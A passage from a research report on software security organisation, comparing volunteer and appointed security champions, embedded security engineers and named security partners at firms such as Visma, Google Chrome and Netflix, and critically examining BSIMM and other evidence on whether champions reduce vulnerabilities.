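Visma recommended that champions be volunteers, but when nobody volunteered, managers appointed someone based on seniority or security experience. Appointees were generally less interested in security or knew less about it, and some found the introduction overwhelming. They needed someone to guide them through the work, which volunteers tended to learn on their own.

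In response, Visma began to prepare an onboarding package with a description of the role, a training plan and invitations to the network's channels. It also planned several levels of champion as a reward. The central team said it already knew about some of the problems but hadn't prioritized them. Iovan and colleagues had the impression that, after the discussions, teams talked more openly about sensitive security problems and were more willing to ask for help.

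#### The 2023 study

Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues returned to Visma for *Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects* (2023), where they surveyed 73 champions and conducted 11 interviews. They found that volunteers and appointees differed notably in their motivation and in how they described their tasks. If the two groups understand the job differently, a team's security may depend on how its champion got the role, even when every team has one.

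The champions still had the problems with onboarding, communication and training that had come up in 2019. Visma's onboarding package may have helped, but it doesn't seem to have solved the problem. The survey may also make the network look healthier than it was. If Visma still had around 300 teams with at least one champion each, the 73 respondents were at most about a quarter of the champions, and people who answer a survey about their role are probably more committed to it than those who don't.

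### How much research there is

In *Care and Feeding of Your Security Champion*, a SINTEF case study, Jaatun and Cruzes (2021) looked at agile teams, which plan and deliver software in short cycles. Such teams often give security activities low priority or don't see why they matter, so Jaatun and Cruzes treat these activities as an innovation that needs a champion to promote it. In their view, every developer should know some security, but each team also needs a person to turn to when things get difficult. They use the case study to propose steps for establishing the role and keeping it going.

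*Establishing a Security Champion in Agile Software Teams* (Aalvik, Nguyen-Duc and colleagues, 2023) is a systematic review of 11 primary studies. It compiles from them 14 steps and 32 actions for setting up a programme, which organisers can use as a checklist. But 11 studies are too few to establish which actions matter most, or which a company with little money could leave out.

The research also comes from a small group of researchers. Cruzes co-wrote both Visma papers, the SINTEF case study and the literature review, and Iovan, who worked at Visma, co-wrote three of the four. Their access to the company made the accounts detailed, and they report plenty of problems. Still, agreement between these papers is weaker support than agreement between separate research groups would be. A company whose teams are less independent might also have different difficulties.

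### Volunteers or appointees?

OWASP's *Security Champions*, a four-year account from a company with more than 15 development teams, describes another network whose organiser tried both approaches. At first, each team leader chose one person. The champions had to attend a weekly two-hour meeting with a discussion of current problems, a lecture and homework. They rarely brought problems to discuss because they didn't yet know enough to notice them. Many stopped coming after a few weeks. Some had never been very interested in security, and they said the amount of material was overwhelming.

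The organiser then limited the network to volunteers, held the meetings every two weeks and replaced the lectures with workshops. About half of the original members came back. They participated more actively and noticed more security problems in their work, but some teams now had no champion.

To fill the gaps, the organiser offered teams a way to avoid some delays. Projects needed approval from the application security team at several points, and waiting for it sometimes held up development. The company let champions do some of this approval work, so a team with a champion was less likely to be delayed, and most teams then wanted one. The organiser also told new employees about the network and asked champions to give 15-minute talks on particular vulnerabilities. Some repeated the talks for their own teams, and the organiser noticed that champions took much more responsibility for security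 after teaching others.

By the end, the network had more members than there were teams. The organiser believes that it improved security and reduced the central team's workload, but gives no figures for either. The company made several changes over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth was due to the incentive. A drawback of the incentive was that some of the people who approved a team's work now belonged to that team.

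Equinor and Bouvet run looser networks. At Equinor, anyone on a development team can join, including designers, testers and outside consultants. Members can go to a weekly coffee morning and a monthly seminar, and they decide whether to pass on occasional news or run regular threat modelling sessions. In *What is a Security Champion*, Equinor asks them to speak up when they see a problem, share experiences and respond to requests for feedback. They need their manager's approval for the time they spend on the network.

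Bouvet modelled its network on those of Equinor and NAV, Norway's labour and welfare administration. The network meets online every month for security news, a talk and a quiz with a symbolic prize. Champions raise security questions in their teams and help them decide what to deal with first. Much of their other work depends on the region, the team and how much time they have.

An informal network takes few resources to start, and few people will resent a role they can define for themselves. But a company that doesn't set minimum duties for champions can't assume that a team with a champion has a threat model, or that anyone is reading its scanner alerts. Neither Equinor nor Bouvet presents its network as guaranteeing these things.

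Relying on volunteers is riskier when a few teams handle most of the sensitive work. In a company with 40 teams, for example, five might look after payments and logins. If each team has an even chance of producing a volunteer, the chance that all five will have one is 1 in 32. The company could have 20 champions and still have none in the team that stores customers' card details.

Appointing people puts a name beside every team, but the OWASP account shows that this can mean little once people stop attending. An organiser who counts only the names may not notice for months. Forrester reports that 83% of effective programmes rely on self-motivated volunteers, but gives no matching figure for ineffective programmes. If that figure is also 83%, there is no evidence here that either volunteering or appointment works better.

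A reasonable compromise is to ask for volunteers everywhere, then appoint someone in each high-risk team that still has no champion. Visma's experience suggests that these appointees will need a more careful introduction than the volunteers, and their managers will have to take other work off them. If an appointee still has no interest after six months, the company would probably do better to find someone else or have a specialist from the central team cover that team for a while.

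## What does a full-time security engineer inside a team add, and what does it cost?

A full-time security engineer can redesign a risky part of a product or spend a week checking whether a suspected flaw is real, which a champion with four hours a week can rarely do. But security engineers are scarce and expensive. In a typical firm from the BSIMM study, putting one in every team would mean hiring about 100 people to join a central team of six, so a company usually has to choose which teams get one.

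### Three ways to assign the engineer

A security engineer can join a product team permanently or for a single project. A company can also keep the engineer in the central security team as the named partner of several product teams. A partner is not strictly an embedded engineer, but companies often use partners for the same purpose.

| | Permanent member of one team | Joins for one project | Named partner of several teams |
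|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets priorities | The product team's manager | The central team chooses the project, and the project's manager plans the work with the engineer | The partner and each product team agree on a list |
| Who judges performance | A manager in the product organisation | A manager in the central team, after asking the project team | A manager in the central team |
| Where the engineer learns from other specialists | At meetings or exchanges, if the company arranges them | In the central team, between projects | In the central team, every day |

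Google's Chrome browser has its own team of permanent security engineers. According to Tabriz, Landers and Blankinship in *Case Study*, Chrome had no such team when it launched in 2008 and relied on engineers who happened to know about security, with advice from Google's central security team and outside firms. Several critical memory faults came to light within two weeks of the launch. About a year later, Google formed a Chrome security team from central staff and new hires.

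That team now belongs to Chrome's engineering organisation, sets Chrome's security standards and runs its reviews. Its members have kept in touch with the central team and Google's other embedded teams through a yearly offsite. Google also encourages security enthusiasts elsewhere in the company to spend 20% of their time on Chrome, and those in Chrome to do the same for other products. An engineer who is the only security specialist in a team of eight needs contact with other specialists even more.

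Microsoft used the project arrangement in 2005, when a security adviser from the central team stayed with a product until release. This arrangement suits work with a clear end, such as replacing a login system. But when the engineer leaves, the team loses much of what the engineer learned about the product, unless a champion or another developer takes over the threat model.

Netflix uses named security partners. *A Pragmatic Approach for Internal Security Partnerships*, from the security newsletter tl;dr sec, summarises a talk by two Netflix employees. Netflix's application security team used to pick an application, look for bugs and send the manager a report. Often nobody fixed the bugs. Product teams also received "high priority" requests from several security groups at once, with no way to tell which mattered most.

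Under the newer arrangement, a product team has one security contact. Before the first meeting, the security staff look up the team's applications, which may number 100 to 150, and check which are open to the internet and what has gone wrong with them before. They then combine requests from the 6 to 12 security groups into an ordered list in a single document. Once the product team agrees to the list, it adds the work to its plans, and the two sides meet every two weeks or every month.

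The partner has little power to make a team accept help. In a job advertisement, Netflix said that it gives engineers the security context to make good decisions instead of controlling them with gates. If a team isn't interested in a partnership, the security staff try again later. This probably improves relationships, but a team that handles sensitive data could turn down help for some time.

By 2022 Netflix had found another weakness in its partnerships, according to tl;dr sec's *Career Advice, Scaling AppSec at Netflix, BSidesSF Summaries*. Each partnership had developed its own way of working, so threat models and plans differed and there was no built-in backup. That makes it harder for a colleague to take over when a partner leaves.

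### What the extra time makes possible

Suppose the web shop's champion suspects that the invoice system sometimes shows one customer's data to another, and finding out would take 30 hours. At four hours a week, the investigation would take the champion seven and a half weeks, even if they did no other security work. A full-time engineer could finish it in a week. A redesign that takes a full-time engineer six months would take five years for a champion who spends a tenth of their time on security.

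Chrome's security team had to do this kind of investigation in 2010, when Google began rewarding outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. A large number of reports arrived, many about WebKit, the outside code that Chrome used to display web pages. Chrome's few engineers didn't yet know all of that code, so the security team learned it and fixed many of the vulnerabilities themselves.

In 2012 the team began a much larger project called Site Isolation, which separates websites inside the browser so that a malicious one can't easily steal data from another. The team expected it to take a year, but it took more than five. Tabriz and colleagues say the team repeatedly had to explain the delay to senior managers, and defended the project partly by showing that it had improved Chrome's code in general. Site Isolation also gave some protection against a class of processor flaws discovered in 2018.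 A champion could not have done this project, and a lone embedded engineer probably couldn't have either.

Full-time specialists can also build secure defaults. Chrome's team maintains a library that makes arithmetic errors less likely to become vulnerabilities. But the people who build such components don't have to be embedded. *Proactive Security at Slack* (Khatchatrian, 2021) describes a central team that wrote a cryptography library for all of Slack's developers and an automated check that steers them away from older ones. The team also moved the processing of uploaded images from the main application to a separate service, which handled about 15 million requests a day.

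A component that every product needs naturally belongs with a central team. *Understanding Roles and Responsibilities*, a chapter by Adkins, Vesuna and colleagues in Google's book on secure and reliable systems, recommends leaving cryptography and complex login and access systems to specialists. An embedded engineer is more useful where the right design depends on how one product works, as it did with Site Isolation.

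Netflix's security team reviewed three years of critical vulnerabilities and concluded that automation or self-service tools would not have found 32% of them. Another 20% would have been less serious if the applications had used Netflix's standard login system, and scanning for known faults in outside software could have prevented or detected 12%. The speakers used the 32% to argue for partnerships. The figure suggests that tools are not enough, but the speakers didn't report how many of those vulnerabilities a partner found, or whether a champion who knew the product might have found them.

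### Adopting the team's deadlines

An embedded engineer works every day with people who want to release the product. Suppose the engineer in the invoice team finds a flaw a week before launch, and the manager who decides the engineer's pay rise has promised the launch date to the rest of the company. The engineer could sincerely conclude that the fix can wait until the next version.

The usual remedy is to have security staff report to someone who is not responsible for the launch. Google's central security team is a peer of the product engineering teams and has its own vice president within engineering. Adkins and colleagues say this lets the team raise problems without the conflicts of interest that other leaders may have. They warn that without such a structure, a security team may be unable to raise serious issues because launches take priority, and product teams may launch quietly to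 avoid the security team.

However, Google doesn't apply this remedy everywhere. The security teams for Chrome and Android are inside those products' engineering organisations and also run the products' security reviews. Chrome still has a formal check. Google's *A look at Chrome's security review* (2023) tells reviewers that "Launch review is a gate". If a design document doesn't discuss security, reviewers can ask for a discussion and put the review aside until the team supplies it.

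At Google, the security champion for a complex product may be a director or vice president, who can choose between a launch and a security fix and find people to do the work. An embedded engineer with such a senior ally doesn't always have to persuade others alone.

There is little evidence that these remedies work. Adkins and colleagues report what has gone well at Google but don't compare reporting lines, and they say that their arrangement may not suit a bank or a public utility. Site Isolation shows that a security team inside a product organisation can keep a project going when it is years late, but that team had its own managers and could make its case to senior leaders. A single engineer who reports to a product manager may have neither advantage.

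A smaller company could split the manager's job between two people. The product manager would decide what the engineer works on each week, while someone in the central team would write the performance review and hear any dispute about a release. Having two managers would create difficulties for the engineer, but the product manager, who wants to release on schedule, would not also decide the engineer's promotion.

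### Leaving security to the engineer

When a team gets a full-time security engineer, its developers may stop thinking about security themselves. If eight developers each submit five changes a week and ask the engineer to spend half an hour reviewing each one, the reviews take 20 hours, half the week that was meant for harder problems. When the engineer is on holiday, developers who rely on these reviews won't ask security questions themselves, such as who should be allowed to see invoices.

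Chrome tries to prevent this by keeping developers involved. Tabriz and colleagues write that the security team "can never own security for all of Chrome". Everyone, including the security engineers, writes code and fixes bugs. Tabriz and colleagues think that security staff who only report faults lose touch with how hard it is to avoid faults when writing code, and that sharing the work reduces the feeling of "us" against "them".

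The security team also makes it easier for developers to take part. It built a fuzz-testing system that started on a single computer under an engineer's desk and by 2019 was in use across Google and outside it. Developers can take tutorials and enter yearly contests with prizes, and security engineers often send bonuses or praise to colleagues who handle security well. Tabriz and colleagues give no figures on whether developers now find or fix a larger share of the faults.

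Slack's experience is some evidence that developers can do more of the security work without an embedded engineer. *Moving Fast and Securing Things* describes a Slack web tool in which developers answer questions about the risks of a new feature and get a checklist suited to it. The central security team also uses the answers to help decide how closely to get involved. Five to ten developers a day contacted that team with questions. As Slack released more features, the number of valid vulnerability reports from outside researchers stayed about the same each month. Slack acknowledges that other factors were involved, and the number of reports also depends on how hard outsiders are looking.

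In *Security for High Velocity Engineering*, Chan draws on ten years as head of security at Netflix to argue that developers should concentrate on what the company hired them to do rather than take on more security work. Chan also does not want specialists to work mainly by helping engineers one at a time, because each conversation helps only one person. Chan prefers a "paved road", a set of well-supported tools that developers may use if they wish. In Chan's early days at Netflix, developers sometimes left passwords and keys in their code. Chan did not ask them to remove these until the security team had given them somewhere safe to put them.

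Chan and the Chrome team agree on much in practice, since both want the easiest way of working to be the secure one. They differ over how to handle the problems that remain. Deciding who should see an invoice, for example, still requires someone who understands the product. If most developers are to concentrate on features, that person has to be a champion or an embedded engineer.

### What researchers have found about mixed teams

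There is less research on embedded engineers than on champions. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (Rajapakse, Zahedi and Babar, 2022) analysed 48 recorded webinars, talks and panel discussions. Speakers complained that it was unclear who owned security testing. Some proposed mixed teams in which developers, operations staff and security specialists share the same goals, and one said that such a team wouldn't be "reaching out every five minutes to the security department".

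The recommendation for mixed teams comes from only two of the 48 recordings, and neither is a test of whether such teams work. Some speakers in the collection also sell security tools, but this matters less here than it would for advice on which scanner to buy.

The interview research covers the problem more than this particular solution. For *Secure Software Engineering in the Financial Services*, Arora, Larios Vargas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 practitioners at 11 financial companies on three continents. They begin from the view that developers can't realistically be expected to become security experts, and cite an earlier study which found that separating security from development delayed fixes. That is a reason to bring the two closer together, but a part-time champion might also remove much of the delay.

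Nägele (2025), in *Information Security in Large-Scale Agile Software Development*, combines interviews with literature reviews, a case study and a survey. Large organisations often had unclear security roles, and central rules conflicted with the freedom of development teams. These problems caused delays, extra costs and quarrels between departments. Nägele argues that a team should have more freedom if it has shown it can build secure software, and proposes a way to assess whether it can.

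The same assessment could help a company place its engineers. A capable team might need only a partner who visits once a month, while a weak team with sensitive data might need a full-time engineer and stricter checks. This use extends Nägele's argument, and the dissertation did not test it. Nägele says that even the original approach needs more research in practice, and that many organisations could not take part because the subject was sensitive.

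### What it would cost a typical company

Weir, Migues and Williams, in *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, give figures for 211 firms that BSIMM assessed between 2008 and 2020. The median firm had 800 developers, 6 central specialists and no champions. (These are three separate medians, so there may not have been a firm with exactly this combination.)

If the 800 developers work in teams of eight, there are 100 teams, or about 17 for each of the six specialists. Even if the specialists did nothing but help product teams, each team would get less than two and a half hours of a specialist's time a week. Larger firms may have even fewer specialists per team. The top tenth of firms by number of developers had at least 7,500, and the top tenth by number of specialists had at least 35. A firm with exactly 7,500 developers and 35 specialists would have about 27 teams of eight per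 specialist.

The company could add people in several ways:

| Arrangement | New security staff | Developer time, in full-time equivalents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A champion in every team, at a tenth of their time | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| An embedded engineer in every team | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Embedded engineers in the 10 riskiest teams, champions in the other 90 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| A partner for every 5 of the 20 riskiest teams, champions in all 100 | 4 | 10 | 14 |

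Champions spend the equivalent of 10 full-time jobs on security instead of building products, but the company doesn't have to recruit anyone. With an embedded engineer in every team, it would have 106 security specialists, or 13 for every 100 developers, more than three times the average in BSIMM14.

The company would also have to keep replacing its embedded security engineers. Chan recalls that engineers at Netflix in the early 2010s stayed for an average of 18 to 24 months. If security engineers stayed that long, a company with 100 of them would need 50 to 67 replacements a year. With 10 embedded engineers it would need 5 to 7, which is still a lot of hiring for a company that started with six specialists.

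The cost also wouldn't fall as the company grew. Chan says central teams such as security and legal have to grow more slowly than the rest of the business. Putting a security engineer in every team would break that rule, because a company that went from 100 teams to 200 would need 100 more security engineers. Tools and libraries are cheaper to extend, because the 200th team can use the same login system as the first.

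Embedding engineers in only the riskiest teams makes the most sense when a few teams account for much of the risk. Suppose that 10 of the 100 teams produce half of the company's serious vulnerabilities. With one engineer per team, an engineer in one of those 10 teams would cover, on average, nine times as many vulnerabilities as an engineer in one of the other 90. If the vulnerabilities were spread evenly, the first 10 engineers would cover only a tenth of them, and the company might do better to spend the money on secure defaults for everyone.

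The company could also move its six specialists into the six riskiest teams. That would add no salary costs, but nobody would be left to write the rules, maintain the shared tools or train champions for the other 94 teams.

All of this depends on knowing which teams are riskiest. Netflix considers how sensitive the data is, how important the application is to the business and how many vulnerabilities outsiders have reported, and it partners only with willing teams. Its own staff called the automated risk scores somewhat arbitrary. A company that relies on a score like this should probably let its specialists overrule it, and review its list of riskiest teams when an internal tool starts handling customers' payments.

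## Do security champions lead to more security work or fewer vulnerabilities?

Firms with security champions do more security work than firms without them, according to the BSIMM assessments, but it is unclear how much of the difference the champions cause. No published study seems to establish whether their software also has fewer vulnerabilities. More security work doesn't guarantee fewer vulnerabilities, since a team can draw threat models, run scanners and attend training and still release an invoice page that shows customers each other's bills.

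### Firms with and without champions

In BSIMM14, Black Duck reported that the 80 firms with security champions scored 25% higher on average than the 50 without, a figure that guides and news articles repeat. The score is the number of security activities a firm carries out from a list of 126, and the average difference was 13 activities. On-demand security training was about 50% more common in firms with champions, and general awareness training was about 40% more common.

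The 25% and the 13 activities are inconsistent. If 13 activities were 25% of the lower average, firms without champions would have averaged 52 activities and firms with champions 65, but Black Duck's charts put both averages below 50. A gap of 13 would then mean that firms without champions averaged less than 37, making the difference at least 35%. The 25% would roughly fit if someone mistakenly divided by the higher average. Firms with champions clearly scored higher, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

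Black Duck writes in the report's opening summary that the decision to run a champion programme has a "measurable impact" on scores. It is more cautious in an appendix on champions, where it describes a correlation and adds that "we don't have enough data to say which is the cause". The appendix also gives two sets of figures for the share of firms that have champions. In one, more than 80% of the highest-scoring firms have them, compared with 20% of the lowest-scoring. In the other, the figures are 88% and 38%.

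Later BSIMM editions add little evidence. According to Information Security Buzz, 92% of the top-scoring fifth of firms in BSIMM15 had champions, compared with fewer than 35% of the bottom fifth, though the same article also gives 90% and 32%. These figures compare how common champions are among high-scoring and low-scoring firms, so they can't confirm the 13 activities. The public summary of Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026) covers AI, supply chains and training, but doesn't compare firms with and without champions.

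The pattern is at least consistent over time. Synopsys, which ran BSIMM before Black Duck, reported in 2020 that 13 of the 15 highest-scoring firms in BSIMM11 had champions. Their champion groups averaged 269 people, so the firms were probably very large.

### Other explanations for the gap

Some of the gap exists by definition, because three of the activities BSIMM counts are about champions: creating or expanding a champion group, training the group, and identifying new members by observation. On the BSIMM15 scorecard, Black Duck credited 67, 41 and 9 firms with these activities, respectively. If only the 67 firms had champions, they averaged 1.7 champion activities each. A similar average in BSIMM14 would explain fewer than two of the 13 activities in the gap.

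The age of a security programme probably explains more of its score than whether it has champions. Older programmes score higher and are more likely to have champions, and Black Duck asks in the appendix whether champions are a cause of the high scores or a consequence of age. A programme that has existed for eight years has had time to write standards, buy scanners and recruit champions.

BSIMM14 lists the security activities of 18 firms at their first and third assessments. Adding these up gives an average of about 31 activities per firm at the first assessment and 53 at the third. The number of firms credited with creating or expanding a champion group rose from 5 to 13, but the numbers for almost every other activity rose too. For example, the number of firms that assigned someone to help developers with code review tools went from 3 to 15, and the number that published their security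 process went from 6 to 18.

Even if champions had added 13 activities at each of the eight extra firms, the average across all 18 would have risen by less than six. Most of the increase must therefore have other causes. One may be the assessment itself, since firms use their scorecards to decide what to do next. BSIMM may also have added activities to its list after the first assessments, which would exaggerate the growth.

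Experience with BSIMM might account for roughly five to six activities of the gap. Of the 80 firms with champions, about 38 (48%) had been assessed more than once, compared with about 11 of the 50 without (22%). The estimate assumes that firms with repeat assessments perform 22 more activities than newcomers. The true contribution could be smaller, because many firms with repeat assessments had only two and because champions may have caused some of the growth. It could also be larger, since the number of assessments is only a loose measure of a programme's age.

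The gap between firms with and without champions is also widest in areas where champions do little of the work. BSIMM14 found the largest differences in strategy and metrics, training, and standards and requirements. Weir and colleagues had earlier sorted BSIMM's activities by who performs them, and assigned 28 of the 34 activities in these areas to the central team. A strong central team could have both done this work and set up the champion network. However, firms with champions also did more code review and security testing, where champions could well have helped.

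### The number of specialists and champions

Weir and colleagues had access to the BSIMM records themselves, which included 322 assessments of the 211 firms in their study. They looked at how many people worked on security, not only at whether a firm had champions. They used the 190 assessments since 2015 and counted how many of 73 central-team activities each firm performed.

| Size of group (logarithm) | Correlation with activities (r) | Share of variation accounted for (r²) |
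|---|---|---|
| Central specialists and champions together | 0.69 | 48% |
| Central specialists alone | 0.56 | 31% |
| Developers | 0.49 | 24% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the number of activities rose in a perfect straight line with the size of the group, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation between assessments that the line accounts for. For specialists and champions together, the correlation is 0.69, so the share is 0.69² = 0.476, or about 48%. Weir and colleagues write that the relationship explains 69% of the variation, but that figure is the correlation, not its square.

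Because the analysis uses the logarithm of the group's size, the line rises as much from 10 people to 100 as from 100 to 1,000. If the relationship were causal, a company that had grown its group from 10 people to 100 would have to add another 900 to get the same benefit again.

Counting champions along with specialists raises the share from 31% to 48%, which is the best evidence in the article that champions matter. The definitions overlap because three of the 73 activities are about champions, but this can't explain much of the increase, since those three could change a firm's result by only about four percentage points.

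Company size is a more serious problem. A bank with 10,000 developers is likely to have more specialists, more champions and more security activities than a firm with 100. Weir and colleagues don't report how strong the link between security staffing and activity would be among firms with similar numbers of developers and programmes of similar age. The ratio of developers to specialists and champions combined had a correlation with activity of only 0.25, which accounts for 6% of the variation. Puzzlingly, the table's label implies that firms with more developers per specialist or champion did slightly more, so the ratio may be inverted. Either way, the amount of activity is much more closely related to the absolute number of security people than to the number per developer.

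The researchers had not predicted the correlation, but they argue that it is reliable because its p-value is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. That makes coincidence very unlikely, but a small p-value can't separate the effect of champions from the effect of being a large company. Their advice to make the champion group "as extensive as possible" goes further than the correlation justifies.

The results also come from firms that volunteered to be assessed, and at least 55 of them were on the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. A firm of 60 developers with no security specialists can't assume that naming six champions would have the same effect.

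### Firms that created or abandoned champion groups

By 2020, 70 of the 211 firms had been through more than one assessment. Weir and colleagues found that many of these firms had created or abandoned a champion group between assessments. From 2016, many firms set up new groups and existing ones generally grew, although some firms made false starts. The share of firms credited with creating or expanding a group fell from 51% in 2012 to 42% in 2020, and was 55% by BSIMM15. Different firms took part in different years, so these percentages don't follow the same companies.

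The firms that started or abandoned a champion network could provide a better test than comparing firms at a single point in time. If champions cause additional security work, a firm that starts a network should gain more activities than a similar firm that doesn't, and a firm that abandons its network should eventually lose some. BSIMM's records contain enough information for at least a rough version of this test, but neither Weir and colleagues nor Black Duck reports how these firms' scores changed.

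The test would still leave some doubt. Weir, Migues and colleagues point out in *Infiltrating Security into Development* that an assessment records what a firm is doing at the time but not when it started. If a firm had no champions in 2016 but had them and 15 more activities in 2019, the records don't show which came first. A new head of security may have introduced all of them in the same month. Similarly, a budget cut could end the champion network and several other activities together.

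Champions probably have some effect on the amount of security work, because they have hours set aside for it and colleagues can ask them for help. But under most of the other explanations, the gap between firms is larger than the champions' own contribution, so a company that starts a network can probably expect fewer than 13 additional activities from it.

### From activity to vulnerabilities

More security work doesn't necessarily mean fewer reported vulnerabilities. In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) studied packages from npm and PyPI, the public collections that JavaScript and Python developers use. OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated tool, had rated each project from 0 to 10 on practices such as reviewing code and publishing a security policy. They compared 15 of these ratings with the number of vulnerabilities that outsiders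 had reported.

The ratings accounted for only 9% to 12% of the variation in vulnerability counts. Packages with higher overall ratings had more reported vulnerabilities, but code review was probably not making them less secure. Zahan and colleagues note that vulnerability data are scarce and that vulnerabilities can take time to discover after a project changes its practices. Popular packages may also have both better practices and more people looking for faults, and when a package has a published security policy, those people know where to report what they find.

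A company that compared the number of vulnerabilities it recorded before and after appointing champions could mistake better detection for worse security. Suppose a product contains 40 vulnerabilities in the year before its team has a champion, and the team finds 10 of them. The following year the product contains only 30, but the champion reads the scanner alerts properly and the team finds 18. The recorded number has risen by 80%, even though the number that nobody has found has fallen from 30 to 12.

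The accounts of Visma's network and the one OWASP describes don't settle the question either, because neither measures whether the products became harder to attack.

### The closest evidence on breaches and faults

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) measured breaches at 2,386 American healthcare organisations over five years. It distinguished proactive investments, made before an organisation had a breach, from reactive ones, made in response to a breach. Its statistical analysis of how soon breaches occurred showed lower breach rates with proactive investment. Johnson added in Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* that proactive investment was also more cost-effective.

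Champions are also a proactive investment, but the investments in the study were security controls at hospitals, many of which probably buy most of their software from other companies. A hospital can also lose patient data through a stolen laptop or a careless employee, and a champion in a development team would prevent neither. The hospitals that invested early may also have been better managed in other ways. The study is a good reason to spend money on security before a breach, but champions are only one of many ways to spend it.

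*Security Incentivization* (2026) reports an experiment in which some teams received small payments for improving the security of their code, while a control group received equivalent payments for improving general code quality. The median number of security issues relative to the amount of code was 0.05 for the teams paid for security, more than a third lower than the control group's 0.08. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.034), though the uncertainty ranges around the two medians overlapped.

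Both groups were paid, so having an incentive can't by itself explain the difference. The difference suggests that teams write code with fewer security issues when they have a reason to focus on security. A champion might give them such a reason by asking about it every week, but the experiment tested payments. A champion who can't offer rewards, and whose manager wants the next feature, might have much less influence.

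### Do teams with champions fix vulnerabilities faster?

In *Building a Security Champions Program*, a guide on the AppSec Santa website, Cankurt claims that teams with champions typically fix vulnerabilities 30–50% faster. Cankurt attributes the figure to "program operator reports" but doesn't name the programmes or cite a study. The guide also omits the number of teams, their starting repair time and the method of comparison. A graphic in the guide puts the figure next to BSIMM14's 25%, which makes both look like research findings.

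In the guide, Cankurt also makes the much bigger claim that repairs take "hours instead of weeks" when a champion sits next to the person who introduced the fault. Going from two weeks to eight hours would cut repair time by more than 95%. Both claims are plausible for some vulnerabilities, but neither is evidence about the average team.

An article from IT Security Guru (2025) reports research showing that companies fix vulnerabilities significantly faster when they can link each one to the code's owners from the start. The article recommends champions as a way to get those owners involved, but the research it mentions is about knowing who owns the code, which a company could do with an accurate list of teams and no champions.

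Other changes can also shorten repair times. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), GitHub's report on the projects it hosts, found that when software automatically proposed an update for a component with a known vulnerability, projects installed the fix in 33 days, 13 days (28%) sooner than other projects. That reduction is close to the lower end of the claim about champions. The projects that turned on automatic updates may have been more careful to begin with, so the tool may not account for the whole difference.

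Semgrep, which sells code scanners, reports an even larger difference. Among the organisations in its data that fixed the largest share of their findings, faults took an average of 4.8 days to fix when a scanner found them in a proposed change, and similar faults took 43 days when a scan of all the code found them. Developers are still working on a proposed change and sometimes can't finish it until they deal with the alert, whereas a full scan may find faults in code that nobody has opened for a year. If a company appoints champions in the same month as it starts scanning proposed changes, its repair times may fall sharply even if the champions do nothing.

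Average repair time can also be misleading by itself. It leaves out unfixed faults, and the median organisation in Semgrep's data fixed only 16.8% of the faults that Semgrep's scanner found in the organisation's own code. For example, a team might fix ten new faults in five days each and ignore ten old ones. If a champion persuades the team to fix the old faults too, after they have been open for 100 days, the average repair time rises from 5 days to 52.5, although the product is safer. A company should therefore also track how many serious faults are still open and how old they are.

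### How a result about firms became one about teams

The press has also overstated BSIMM's result. BSIMM14 compared firms, but ITPro's *Agile development has a security problem* says that BSIMM found that "teams with security champions score 25% higher on average" than teams without them. BSIMM14 gives each firm one score, and a firm with champions in 10 of its 100 teams counts as having champions.

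Comparing teams within the same company would be much more persuasive. Those teams usually share a central security team, tools and a budget, so the company's age and size couldn't explain a difference between them. A reader of the ITPro article could reasonably think that BSIMM had already ruled out those explanations.

Synopsys's own blog post correctly gives the 25% as a difference between firms, but it repeats that champions have a "measurable impact" and omits the doubts about cause and effect in the appendix. Information Security Buzz goes further and recommends champions because of their "strong link with success". Success here means a high BSIMM score, and having champions contributes directly to that score.

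### What a proper test would take

A company could produce better evidence by comparing its own teams, as Cankurt recommends. It could ask which teams want a champion, randomly choose which of them get one this year, and give the others one next year. This would be fairer than simply comparing teams that have champions with teams that don't, because teams that volunteer are probably more interested in security already. All the teams would need the same scanners, and outside testers would have to examine their products equally thoroughly without knowing which teams had champions.

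The company would also need many teams. Suppose that testers find an average of four serious vulnerabilities a year in each team's product, and that a champion reduces this by a quarter. With 20 teams in each group, the testers would expect to find 80 vulnerabilities without champions and 60 with them. If the counts varied only by chance, the trial would have about a 40% probability of detecting the effect at the usual standard of statistical significance. Real teams also differ in other ways, so the probability would be lower.

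With 150 teams in each group, the expected numbers would be 600 and 450, and the trial would almost certainly detect the difference. Visma, with about 300 teams, would have been large enough to run such a trial when it set up its network. Most companies are too small and would have to pool their results with others.

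## Do these practices change what engineers treat as normal?

Security tests, workshops and new champions often make developers more aware of security, but there is little evidence that they change developers' habits. In the studies that followed teams afterwards, daily routines changed little or unevenly. The people in those teams mostly blamed a lack of time, support and priority from their managers.

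### What would count as a changed norm

A norm is a team's shared expectation about what its members do and should do, which holds without an outsider enforcing it. A security task has become a norm when developers do it without being asked, expect it of their colleagues, and keep doing it after the champion, consultant or embedded engineer who introduced it has left.

Suppose the web shop's champion wants the team to ask, before building a page, who can open each invoice. Developers who can explain why the question matters are aware of the problem. If they answer it because a release form has a box for it, they are complying with a rule. Asking the question has become a norm if, a year after the champion moves to another team, a developer planning a refund page raises it and nobody finds this odd.

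Developers can know a great deal about security and still not act on it. In *Security Responses in Software Development*, Lopez, Sharp and colleagues cite a series of experiments in which students, freelancers and professional developers did not store passwords securely unless explicitly instructed to.

While a rule is being enforced, it is hard to tell whether engineers see the practice as normal or are only complying. If every release needs a threat model, every release will have one, whatever the developers think of it. A company could learn more from tasks that no rule requires. For example, if a team starts 12 optional threat models in the champion's last three months and 11 in the three months after the champion leaves, it has probably adopted the habit. If the number falls to 2, the champion was probably responsible for most of the earlier ones.

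Researchers often discuss norms as part of security culture. Ertan, Crossland and colleagues (2018) reviewed this literature for the UK government in *Everyday Cyber Security in Organisations*. They described security culture as including shared norms and values, and reported that habit has an important influence on whether employees follow security policy. But they considered the evidence on changing behaviour "inconsistent and poor", and said they could not conclusively recommend what works.

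### A year after a penetration test

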